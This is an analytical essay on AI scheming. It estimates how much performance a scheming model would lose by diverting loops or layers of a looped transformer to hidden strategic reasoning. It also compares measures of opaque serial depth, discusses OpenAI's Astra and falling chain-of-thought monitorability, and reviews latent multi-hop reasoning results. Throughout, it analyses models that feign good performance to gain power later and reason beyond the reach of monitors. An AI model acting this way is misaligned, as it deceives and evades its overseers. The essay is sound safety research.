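Neither study calculates what a model would lose by giving one of its loops to strategic reasoning, but the law for equal depths allows an illustrative estimate. Take the model with eight loops, and let d again be the length of each token's list of numbers. A layer has 12d² parameters. The four layers outside the loop therefore have 48d², and the shared block has 26d², which is two layers plus a small component that feeds in the original input at each loop. Using the unrounded exponent of 0.459, the effective parameter count is

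48d² + 8^0.459 × 26d² ≈ 115.5d².

If one loop goes to strategic reasoning and the task gets the other seven, this becomes

48d² + 7^0.459 × 26d² ≈ 111.5d²,

a fall of about 3.5%. The fitted value of α is 0.199, so the parameter term of the loss rises by a factor of (115.5 ÷ 111.5)^0.199, or about 0.7%. In the standard 20-layer model, a schemer that diverted two layers would take the same number of serial steps away from the task. It would lose 10% of the parameters outside the vocabulary, and the parameter term would rise by about 2.1%.

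The same calculation for the other looped models gives:

| Loops | Layers in one loop | Effective parameters lost with one loop | Lost with as many layers of the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 8.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.5% | 10% |

Diverting a loop thus does half as much damage as diverting the equivalent separate layers in a two-loop model, and about a third as much in an eight-loop model. Training methods shift these figures in the expected direction. The eight-loop model loses 2.7% of its effective parameters with the exponent for truncated backpropagation and 5.4% with the exponent for hyperconnections.

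These percentages apply only to the parameter term, so they have to be converted into changes in loss. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between model size and training text, the law implies that the parameter term makes up β ÷ (α + β), or about 65%, of the loss above E. With E at 1.57 nats, the term is about 0.54 nats for the eight-loop model at the largest budget. Losing one loop then raises the loss by roughly 0.004 nats, compared with 0.010 for losing two layers of the standard model.

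This is a small amount. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point varied by 0.001 to 0.003 nats (one standard deviation), and a slightly wrong learning rate could add as much as 0.005. The fitted law's predictions are typically off by about 0.010 nats, so the estimate depends on the smoothness of the curve and not on direct measurement. Still, random variation between runs doesn't prevent gradient descent from acting on a small difference within one run. Whether it does depends on training slack, which neither study measured.

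The estimate depends a good deal on whether the schemer can confine its strategic reasoning to one loop. The ten steps that Carlsmith assumes would fill one of the block's two layers. If that layer is used for strategic reasoning in one loop and for the task in the other seven, the loss rises by about 0.002 nats. If it is used for strategic reasoning in all eight loops, the model loses 27% of its effective parameters and the loss rises by about 0.035 nats.

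A more serious limitation is that every model in the main comparison was 20 layers deep, so the law measures the effect of sharing parameters but not the separate effect of depth. A schemer that diverts a loop loses both the extra use of the shared parameters and two layers of serial computation. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the smaller runs with effective depths of 18 and 24 and found nearly the same exponent, 0.47. But they changed the depth by adding or removing layers outside the block, and each comparison was again between models of equal depth. These runs show that the value of sharing is stable, but not how much the missing steps would matter. If a task needs every step, as three-digit addition seems to in Huginn, the true penalty must be far above the estimated 0.004 nats. On most tokens of ordinary text, the penalty may be close to that estimate.

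### A check against loops at test time

The experiments of Prairie and colleagues provide a partial check, because they did vary depth while the parameters stayed the same. They ran each trained model with different numbers of loops T and found that the loss follows

L(T) = L∞ + Z e^(−zT),

where L∞ is the level at which it settles, and Z and z are constants. Each loop removes the same fraction of the excess loss that remains. A power law, under which late loops would keep more of their value, fitted the results less well.

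The published losses let us estimate the constants for one model, which has 140 million parameters and was trained with an average of eight loops. Its loss was 3.28 nats after one loop, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight. On the fitted curve, each loop removes about 60% of the remaining excess loss. The second loop lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats and the eighth by about 0.001, though the eighth loop's figure could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0016 because the published losses are rounded.

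The eighth loop is therefore worth even less here than the 0.004 nats estimated from the other study. One likely reason is that this model was trained with random loop counts and so learned to predict well after only a few loops, whereas the other law compares models trained with a fixed number of loops. In an experiment closer to that comparison, Prairie and colleagues trained separate models with an average of four and eight loops on the same amount of text. The losses were 2.477 and 2.453, a difference of 0.006 nats per loop. This probably overstates the value of a loop, because how they sampled loop counts at that stage put the four-loop model at a disadvantage. The models differ too much to expect closer agreement, but all the estimates are a few thousandths of a nat or less.

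Random loop counts increase the penalty for delay, as they do in Huginn. Training here draws the number of loops from a Poisson distribution, so a model that averages eight loops sometimes gets only three or four, where one loop makes a large difference. When the fitted curve is averaged over this distribution, starting the task one loop late raises a schemer's expected loss by about 0.01 nats, roughly ten times the penalty at exactly eight loops.

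A model trained with more loops also makes slower progress per loop. Prairie and colleagues found that z is inversely proportional to the average number of loops in training, so a model trained with twice as many needs about twice as many to get equally close to its final loss. It spreads its work over the loops it usually gets instead of finishing early with half of them to spare. This limits how much serial compute a schemer gains when a developer trains with more loops.

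Running more loops than the training average barely helps with the task. Another model, which has 350 million parameters and was trained with an average of eight loops, had a perplexity of 10.09 at eight loops and 10.11 at sixteen. As in Huginn, a schemer could use the extra loops if it kept its answer intact, though training rarely uses many more loops than the average.

### Parameters against steps

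These figures change the comparison between a schemer's extra computation and its simpler goal. Carlsmith compared 0.1% of compute with 0.0001% of parameters, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 if 1% of compute is worth as much as 1% of parameters. That assumption is reasonable for a standard transformer, since 1% of the layers contains 1% of the parameters outside the vocabulary. In the eight-loop model, one loop is 10% of the depth but only 3.5% of the effective parameters. Giving up 1% of the serial steps is then about as bad as losing 0.35% of the parameters, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 350.

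A schemer that diverts a whole loop does much worse, giving up 3.5% to save 0.0001%, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1. The loss and the saving are equal only if strategic reasoning takes up about three parts in 100,000 of one loop. That fraction falls to about two in 100,000 if the saved parameters are outside the shared block, and rises to about five in 100,000 if they are inside it, where the model would have used them eight times.

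A loop in this model has two layers, or about 20 serial steps by Carlsmith's estimate. Three parts in 100,000 of that is less than a thousandth of a step, which is too short for any chain of reasoning. Reasoning could take up such a small share only by running in parallel with the task and using a tiny part of the block's width. In a trillion-parameter model of this design, the shared block would have about 350 billion parameters, and the break-even share would be about ten million of them, used for strategic reasoning in a single loop. Carlsmith's generous limit for one concept was a million parameters, so ten million would hold perhaps ten concepts, which might be enough for a simple piece of strategic reasoning.

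If the model can't switch those parameters to other work in the remaining loops, the limit drops to about 600,000. It also drops if a schemer's simpler goal saves fewer parameters. With Carlsmith's lower figure of 50 parameters saved, strategic reasoning could use only about 500 parameters in one loop before it cancelled the saving. The value of φ therefore affects the outcome much less than whether strategic reasoning can run in parallel and how much simpler a schemer's goal is.

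### Hubinger's view of compute and simplicity

Looping ought to matter most if Hubinger is right that extra computation makes training favour simple algorithms. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger sees the steady growth of models as evidence that training will increasingly do so. On this view, a schemer that stores only a simple goal and works out the rest each time becomes more likely as available computation increases.

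A looped model has fewer parameters per serial step than a standard transformer, so saving a parameter is worth more. In the eight-loop model, saving 1% of the effective parameters makes up for losing almost 3% of the serial steps, compared with 1% in a standard transformer. Hubinger's view predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift is about threefold. By Carlsmith's figures, it would have to be about a thousandfold before a simpler goal made up for the extra reasoning.

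More loops would not necessarily shift the balance much further. If one extends the fitted law to 32 loops of the same block, 1% of the serial steps is still worth about 0.36% of the effective parameters. A fixed amount of reasoning would take up a smaller share of the steps, so the penalty for it would fall, but no faster than that share. This assumes that added loops always keep some value. Schwethelm and colleagues tested no more than eight loops and describe their formula as an approximation for the range before returns level off. If returns do level off, as they do in the test-time curves of Prairie and colleagues, the last steps could become worth almost nothing compared with parameters, and Hubinger's effect could be much larger than threefold.

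Hubinger's evidence includes the poor performance of networks just large enough to fit their training data. This may not carry over to language models, since Rohin Shah has objected that current ones don't fit theirs. The comparison with parameters also captures only one way simplicity could help a schemer, which is by freeing parameters for something else. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, another part of Carlsmith's study, raises the possibility that gradient descent is biased toward simple functions regardless of any parameters they save, for example by fitting a row of dots with a straight line rather than a complicated curve. This bias could be stronger than the parameter saving implies. Scaling laws can't detect it because they record how low the loss gets, not which of several equally good solutions training has found.

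## How much hidden serial depth deployed models have

The scaling laws estimate the performance lost to a diverted loop in models with about 20 effective layers. Commercial models are deeper, so a fixed amount of strategic reasoning takes up a smaller share of their depth. Developers seldom publish how many layers their best models have, and layer counts are hard to compare because designs differ in how much serial computation each layer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose measuring opaque serial depth, the longest serial computation a system can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

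### Depth as the length of a circuit

The measure comes from complexity theory. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that carry numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, and the other applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. A circuit that adds a million numbers in pairs needs almost a million gates but has a depth of only 20.

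Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C.

The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input could make a network that computes for a long time look shallow. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network itself is such a circuit if its long sums are split into pairwise additions. The count of nine steps for the tiny network earlier is such a bound.

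Opaque depth is depth measured only along the paths between points in the computation that we mark as readable. In an ordinary language model every written token is a readable point, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass, however long the answer. The table shows how this path grows in three designs. L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers for each token, S the number of tokens in the text, and C the number of steps in a latent chain of thought, where the model feeds its final state back into the first layer instead of writing a token.

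| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log S + log d) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + S) × log d |
| Latent chain of thought | L × C × (log S + log d) |

In a standard transformer, information can reach later tokens only through attention, and each use of attention also moves it up a layer, so the path ends after L layers. A recurrent layer passes its state to the next token at the same level, so the path can also run along the whole text. With a latent chain of thought, the path goes through all the layers C times, once per latent step. For 100 layers and 10,000 tokens or latent steps, the three path lengths are about 100, 10,100 and 1,000,000, ignoring the logarithms.

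A looped transformer normally belongs in the first row, with its effective depth in place of L. This holds as long as each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. The memory-saving version of Huginn breaks this condition. The serial path can then return to the start of the loop at every token, so its length grows with the text, much as in a latent chain of thought.

### Two counts for one model

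Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Bound on depth | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The smallest model has 22 layers that look back over only the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. Its other four layers look at the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181. Reading the input and producing the output add 48:

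22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Doubling the length of the text adds two steps to each of four layers, so length barely affects serial depth. The number of layers accounts for nearly all the difference between the models.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the work of Sheffield and colleagues, arrives at a much lower figure for the same model:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

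Its rules allow a circuit of at most 10²⁶ gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. The model's weights are constants, so they can be built into the gates, and one gate can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the results and apply the network's simple function. The same work takes three steps under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Gemma's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two fit on one wire, and many of the long sums need one round fewer.

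Much of the remaining difference comes from normalisation, in which the model rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. Each layer does this four times on the full list of numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put all four in the serial path at 17 steps each, or 68 of the layer's 169 steps. Redwood Research computes two of them in parallel with the multiplications that follow and counts about three steps for each of the other two.

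Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other, even though one is 2.3 times the other for the same model. A depth figure is informative only when compared with another from the same method, so Redwood Research suggests that developers with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

Carlsmith's percentage also depends on the choice of unit. He allowed fewer than 10,000 steps for 1,000 layers, but the largest Gemma 3 model exceeds 10,000 steps with only 62 layers. For the smallest model, ten steps are 0.2% of the higher step count and 0.5% of the lower one, while one of its 26 layers is 3.8% of the total. No model could decide anything in ten additions, so the layer is probably still the better unit for measuring a piece of strategic reasoning, and circuit depth is more useful for comparing designs.

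### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user of their measure choose which points count as readable, while Redwood Research sets a rule. Tokens count as readable if they got their meaning from pre-training on human text, code or images, and if later training has neither added new kinds of output nor turned the tokens into a code for something else. They still count after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it garbles the chain of thought. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but a model whose written reasoning people can't understand scores the same as one whose reasoning is clear.

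The rule for what counts as readable matters most for designs that lie between text and latent reasoning. Some models feed back a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable because it consists of tokens and training hasn't changed, while Redwood Research would not because no such blend occurred in pre-training. Across a thousand steps of reasoning, this judgement changes the calculated hidden depth by a factor of a thousand. The disagreement doesn't affect looped models, since neither method counts the state between two loops as readable.

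### Loops and years of scaling

Repeating a model's whole forward pass k times for each token multiplies its depth by k, while repeating only a middle block multiplies just that block's depth. For Huginn, which uses vectors of 5,280 numbers, the formula for standard transformers gives about 81 steps per layer on a text of 4,096 tokens. The total is roughly 650 steps with one loop, 10,700 with 32 and 41,800 with 128.

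Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Redwood Research found none above 17,000 serial steps, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Huginn is therefore within the ordinary range at its usual 32 loops, despite having only eight distinct layers, but well beyond it at 128.

Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. In the open models that Redwood Research compared, depth rises roughly as the fourth root of active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. Standard scaling laws recommend increasing active parameters as the square root of training compute, and compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Together these give

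5^(1/2 × 1/4) = 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

times the depth each year, or a doubling every three to four years. Running a whole model twice adds as much depth at once. By the same arithmetic, four loops are worth about seven years.

The figure of 1.22 is a projection from three separate trends. Measured year by year, open models have hardly become deeper, so looping twice may equal more than four years of growth in depth. But a developer who loops a model usually also gives it fewer layers, for example by replacing 120 layers with two passes through 60, so the total depth may not change.

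The comparison with years of scaling is a poor guide to cost, since the developer pays for each extra loop on every training token. But a developer can train a looped model with few loops and try more later, while an ordinary model's depth is fixed before training. The user then pays for the added loops. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum essay from September 2026, its author sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than about a standard one with the same maximum depth, but is more concerned about looped models overall because their depth can be raised after training. Steps added only after training can't weaken the speed penalty during training, though they could give an existing schemer more time to think.

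### Steps that can't carry an argument

Circuit depth counts every operation on the longest path, whatever it does. Redwood Research reports an embarrassing case for its own measure, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers, and each run takes 100 steps:

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200.

These steps make up most of the model's measured depth, but each run of them takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so training cannot turn it into reasoning. Redwood Research regards the high score as a flaw in the definition. The size of the flaw is unclear. Redwood's document reports that the longest path without these operations is only 25% shorter, but removing 12,200 steps from a total of at most 17,000 should shorten it by about 70%.

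Kimi-K3 is harder to assess because its attention layers maintain a running state as they process text, which makes its measured depth higher than that of a standard transformer its size. Redwood Research considers this a real concern, though probably a smaller one than the same depth from stacked layers. It suggests that the measure could be improved by weighting each serial path by the amount of computation on it. This would also suit the speed argument, in which a step matters only if a model could have used it for the task or for strategy.

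The number of parameters is no guide to depth either. Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small networks but use only a few for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes bounds on depth, which are generally about 28% above their hand counts. It gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such models are probably shallower. However, their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so much of the difference comes from the number of layers. They also used a text of 512 tokens for the example, but a text that short would lower Gemma's count by only about 130 steps.

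The same safety threshold can be strict or lenient depending on how serial operations are counted. The forum essay cites researcher Fabien Roger's proposal that a model be described as relying mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Roger puts GPT-3's forward pass at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. Gemma 3 27B, at 11,662 steps on the hand count, would exceed the threshold on its ninth loop.

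Geoffrey Irving, another researcher quoted in the essay, doubts that thresholds this high mean much. The circuit complexity experts he consulted told him that a depth limit has to be very low before it rules out anything significant, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". His objection counts against any claim that present models are too shallow to scheme between tokens. It counts less against the speed argument, which depends only on strategic reasoning displacing useful work.

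### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The most direct public statement about the depth of a leading commercial model is a post on X by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese technology site IT之家 dates the post to 2 September 2026 in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). As quoted in the forum essay, Pachocki says the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's "present frontier models, including Astra" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

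The statement doesn't give a number of layers or loops, and it doesn't define depth. IT之家 adds its own explanation that depth means the number of layers a model computes in sequence. GPT-4's depth is uncertain, but if the 120 layers Carlsmith cites is right, Astra has an effective depth of between 60 and 240 layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), a commentary on the controversy, guesses that leading models have around 100. Strategic reasoning that fills one layer would take up 1.7% of the depth with 60 layers and 0.4% with 240. At about 82 steps per layer, 240 layers would come to nearly 20,000 steps, slightly more than any open model that Redwood Research measured.

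The post also doesn't mention loops. The Information claimed that Astra uses them, and the closest thing to confirmation is indirect. According to Kahn (2026), who covered the dispute for Fortune, Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies some looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

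Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, suggests that The Information may have misunderstood the method or meant a different technique. He points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the written chain of thought. A looped model might need to write fewer intermediate tokens, but a larger model might too. Kahn also writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less compute. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped models had fewer parameters but predicted text slightly worse for the same compute.

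Two estimates go further than these statements, though no published measurement supports either. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, and concludes that Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. For example, if the previous model had 80 layers, Astra could have 240 and still be within a factor of two of 120. The forum essay guesses three to four loops, assuming that a looped model starts from a stack somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

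### Whether the depth could rise

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, objected that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with adjustable depth that OpenAI currently runs at a low setting. In remarks quoted in the forum essay, he asks whether OpenAI could get better performance from Astra by running it at much greater depth, perhaps after a little further training. He also asks whether the model's ability to reason without writing has jumped above trend, and whether its design makes it natural to add much more depth in a later training run.

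Results from open models suggest that increasing the number of loops after training would have limited use unless the model was trained for it. Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, and Huginn's scores levelled off. A developer who wants useful extra loops generally has to include them in training, which takes more compute and pushes the model to use those loops for the task.

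The largest looped models have not used more loops over time. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, and Ouro ran four. Loopie runs two, according to a literature summary that the essay's author had a language model write. It has 20 billion parameters and uses two billion per token. The author sees this pattern as some reason to doubt that there will be a race towards hundreds of loops, but calls it a key uncertainty. Nobody outside the large companies knows whether the pattern holds for models of Astra's size.

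The cap Pachocki describes may also apply only to each token. If Astra reused stored states across loops, as Huginn's memory-saving version does, its depth per token could be within a factor of two of GPT-4's while its opaque depth over a whole answer was far greater. Nothing in the post indicates that Astra does this, but we can't rule it out from the phrase "depth of the computation graph" without knowing whether the graph covers one token or a whole answer.

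### Lower monitorability as evidence of depth

OpenAI's own tests provide a less direct clue. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI reported in the system card it published with Astra on 3 September that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important part of it. A deeper model can do more computation between one written token and the next, so a monitor that reads only the text would miss more.

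Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. According to Forkast, he has said that complex environments blur the line between intended and unintended actions, that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that better pre-training lets them perform well without writing their reasoning down. Tech Brew likewise reports his view that models have become better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words.

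Better pre-training and greater depth would lower monitorability in much the same way, since both let a model do more in a single pass, but they affect the speed argument differently. Greater depth adds serial steps, so strategic reasoning takes up a smaller share of them. Better pre-training doesn't change the number of steps, but it may teach the model to do more in each, so that both the task and the strategic reasoning need fewer. We can't tell from lower monitorability which of the two happened, or whether Astra loops at all.

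Pachocki's assurance also covers only the models OpenAI had in early September. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which chief executive Sam Altman called "very token-efficient", according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model that did more of its serial work inside each pass would probably write fewer tokens per answer, but training it to write more concisely could equally have that effect.

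## Whether scheming needs many serial steps, and what reasoning models show

The share of a model's depth that strategic reasoning takes up depends on how many serial steps the reasoning needs, and the figure used so far, ten steps, is Carlsmith's guess. Alignment researchers have argued about the number in online forums, mostly with a single forward pass of an ordinary transformer in mind. They disagree about whether deceptive planning would fit into one pass and whether training would ever produce it there.

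### Deception in one forward pass

Sceptics argue that a transformer can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass, because longer numbers take more additions to multiply and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They invite doubters to ask GPT-4 for the product of two five-digit numbers without a calculator. Knowing the product would directly help a model predict text. It would help far less to reason that seeming trustworthy now will bring power later, and that the next word should therefore be "purple". If training can't teach a model to do the multiplication, the sceptics see little reason to expect it to teach this kind of scheming.

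The sceptics also think that people watch a model plan over many tokens of text and then credit a single forward pass with the same ability. Nobody expects an image classifier to act against its users, although it too learns that people and machines exist. Researchers can usually trace what they find inside a network to its training data, so the sceptics doubt that a network would contain complex machinery that goes unused until deployment.

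The other side replies that the reasoning is short. The thought that ends in "purple" has about six steps, and GPT-4 probably does something comparable whenever it predicts what a liar in a conversation will say next, since it is hard to see how else it could continue the conversation without first writing down the lie's purpose. An image labeller is safe because it lacks the relevant goals and abilities. The part of a schemer that picks actions by how well they serve its goal would be in use throughout training, where it would pick good behaviour.

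Predicting what a liar will say is easier than lying, because the story supplies the liar's motive. But the example suggests that the length of the reasoning alone does not prevent scheming.

### What multiplication shows about depth

The sceptics' premise is weaker than it looks. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), constant-depth circuits can multiply two numbers of any length. Longer numbers need more additions, but a wide enough circuit can do them at the same time. This theorem about circuits doesn't show that a transformer can learn the method.

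In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer in the usual way to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% of the products right. A 12-layer model did no better. They then trained the two-layer model on examples that at first included the written working, and removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until none was left. This model got every product right. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collects the ones it needs. The models trained in the usual way learned the first and last digits of the answer but never the middle ones. With an extra training signal for keeping a running sum, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any written working.

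*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reported a 12-layer transformer that could multiply two 15-digit numbers without writing out intermediate results. Such models still get several forward passes, because they generate the answer one token at a time.

Current transformers therefore fail at multiplication because of how they learn, not because they are too shallow. This refutes the sceptics' premise, but part of their conclusion may still be right. Training can miss a short computation that fits easily into the network and would lower the loss directly, so it could also miss strategic reasoning, which helps less directly. The remedy that Bai and colleagues used is less reassuring, because a developer who trains a reasoning model to write less and less might teach it to do silently what it used to write out, including any strategic reasoning.

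Depth does limit performance on some tasks. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could combine a long list of operations in order, such as successive rotations of an object. The hardest versions have no known shallow shortcut. Without written steps, a two-layer transformer kept track of about 8 operations, a four-layer one about 30 and an eight-layer one about 110. Building on an earlier result about circuits, they prove that a model with any fixed number of passes does no better than guessing once the list is long enough. They note that this also applies to a fixed number of loops, though more depth lets the model handle longer lists before it fails.

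An eight-layer network that can follow 110 operations has more than enough depth for an argument of six or ten steps. However, the researchers trained those networks on this one task and gave them the correct running result at every position. Qwen3-32B, a far larger general model, named the final orientation correctly in 62% of cases with four rotations when it could write out its reasoning. With filler in place of the reasoning, it scored at most 3%. It did equally badly on versions of the puzzle that a shallow circuit can solve, so here too the limit was what the model had learned to do without writing out its reasoning.

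### Combining facts without writing

Strategic reasoning is more like combining known facts than tracking rotations. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models generally answered well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they knew each fact separately. They could answer without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and often when one was a real fact from pre-training.

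An ordinary transformer can look up two facts in succession only if it stores the first in an earlier layer than the second. A looped model can store them in either order, because it can look up the second fact on its next pass through the block. But storage order can't fully explain why models fail to combine facts, because Llama 3 8B still couldn't combine them when Balesni and colleagues forced it to store them in the right order.

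A schemer's premises may be easier to combine than these invented facts, because papers and forum posts on deceptive alignment lay out the whole argument in one place, from the distant goal to why performing well helps achieve it. Carlsmith points out that GPT-4 could already summarise the idea when asked, and that future models may have read his study. Such a model could recall the strategy and would only have to work out that the strategy applies to its own case.

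Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions that require chaining real facts. In one two-step question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning, using the setting that worked best for the two newer models.

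| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend is clearly upward. Gemini's figures are less certain because its hidden reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, and sees a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

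The number of facts to recall seems to matter as much as the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables with the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than three-quarters of the time. Adding meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question also raised Gemini's score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. As He and colleagues explain, filler gives a transformer more width but no more depth, so at least part of what looks like serial reasoning benefits from parallel work.

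These results suggest that 2025 models would have struggled to derive a six-step strategy from scattered knowledge in a single pass. A familiar strategy, or one whose premises were all in the prompt, would have been much easier.

### Thinking in parallel, or only once

If strategic reasoning can run in parallel with the task, its length matters much less. The multiplication model shows how a transformer can spread work over positions. A schemer could similarly consider its situation while it reads the prompt, which may be thousands of tokens long, and the tokens of its answer could then pick up the conclusion through attention. Reasoning while reading would not reduce the number of serial steps available for writing the answer.

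Like Huginn's spare loops after the answer, this is better suited to checking for an opportunity than to deciding to perform well. That decision may have to come before any work on the task, however wide the model is. A standard transformer also adds a delay, because if the model reaches its conclusion in layer 20, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 on. The memory-saving version of Huginn, in which new tokens read the final loop of earlier ones, would let later tokens use the conclusion almost from the start.

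Reusing a conclusion also spreads its cost. If k steps of strategic reasoning serve M tokens with N serial steps each, they take up a share of

k ÷ (M × N).

With Carlsmith's figure of ten steps out of 10,000, reasoning about scheming takes up 0.1% of the steps if the model repeats it for every token. If the model does it only once in a text of 1,000 tokens, the share is 0.0001%, which happens to equal his upper estimate for the share of parameters that a simpler goal saves.

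People disagree more about whether a conclusion can survive from one episode to the next. In the forum dispute, one side supposes that a model will think about deception a few times during training and then remember the result, so that the extra computation is spread over the whole of training. Others ask why gradient descent would produce such a memory. The reply is that a model thinks in the forward pass and learns in the backward pass, so deceptive reasoning that improves a prediction becomes stronger. This only works if the reasoning improves the prediction. Even then, gradient descent strengthens whatever led to the good answer, and doesn't store a conclusion together with the reasons for it. What it strengthens could be a direct link from the situation to making an effort.

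Carlsmith counts the space that a stored conclusion takes up in parameters or external memory against the schemer's simplicity, but that space is probably tiny. A large model stores an enormous number of facts and rules, and a penalty strong enough to remove one more rule would also remove much of the model's knowledge. But if the conclusion takes up as much space as Carlsmith allows for one concept, it could still use up all the space saved by having a simpler goal. Schemers that store the conclusion would then have neither a clear disadvantage in speed nor a clear advantage in simplicity.

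Carlsmith also raises the possibility that, once a stored conclusion makes the model perform well, training fixes the conclusion in place and removes the goals that led to it. The model would then no longer be a schemer, because it would be working hard from habit and not for a distant goal.

The check for an opportunity is harder to store because its result can change. A schemer that checks too often neglects its task and is penalised in training, while one that checks too rarely gives people more time to improve their control over it. A schemer might also do worse for reasons unrelated to speed. Carlsmith imagines two people stacking bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and one for love of the work, and suspects that the second would be better at it, though he calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. Looping wouldn't change that difference.

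### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Models that write out long chains of thought were already using thousands of serial steps before recurrent depth got news coverage. If a shortage of steps were the main thing preventing models from scheming, these should have been among the first to scheme. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test because its training put little pressure on how it reasoned.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and for each question the model produced 16 outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit later raised to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the required format, and that the average response grew longer during training. The reward did not penalise length. The training algorithm, GRPO, may also have encouraged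 longer responses, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in it that can make incorrect responses progressively longer.

In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 forum post, Fabien Roger notes that R1 and similar models can reason about consequences, know a lot about AI training and have plenty of room to think about takeover. Yet he reports that their written reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training tasks, even for R1-Zero, whose reasoning nobody trained to look harmless. Roger guesses that speed penalties don't matter for such models and that something else must explain the absence of scheming.

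A written plan takes up at least as large a share of the model's computation as Carlsmith's silent one. A scheming passage of 100 tokens would be 0.3% of a 32,768-token output, three times his 0.1%. But the passage doesn't reduce the model's reward unless it makes the output hit the length limit or distracts the model from the problem. A developer could add a length penalty, the written equivalent of a ponder cost. If an output of the maximum length lost 0.1 points of reward and a correct answer earned one point, the scheming passage would lose about 0.0003 points, which is easy to miss among the differences in reward between right and wrong answers.

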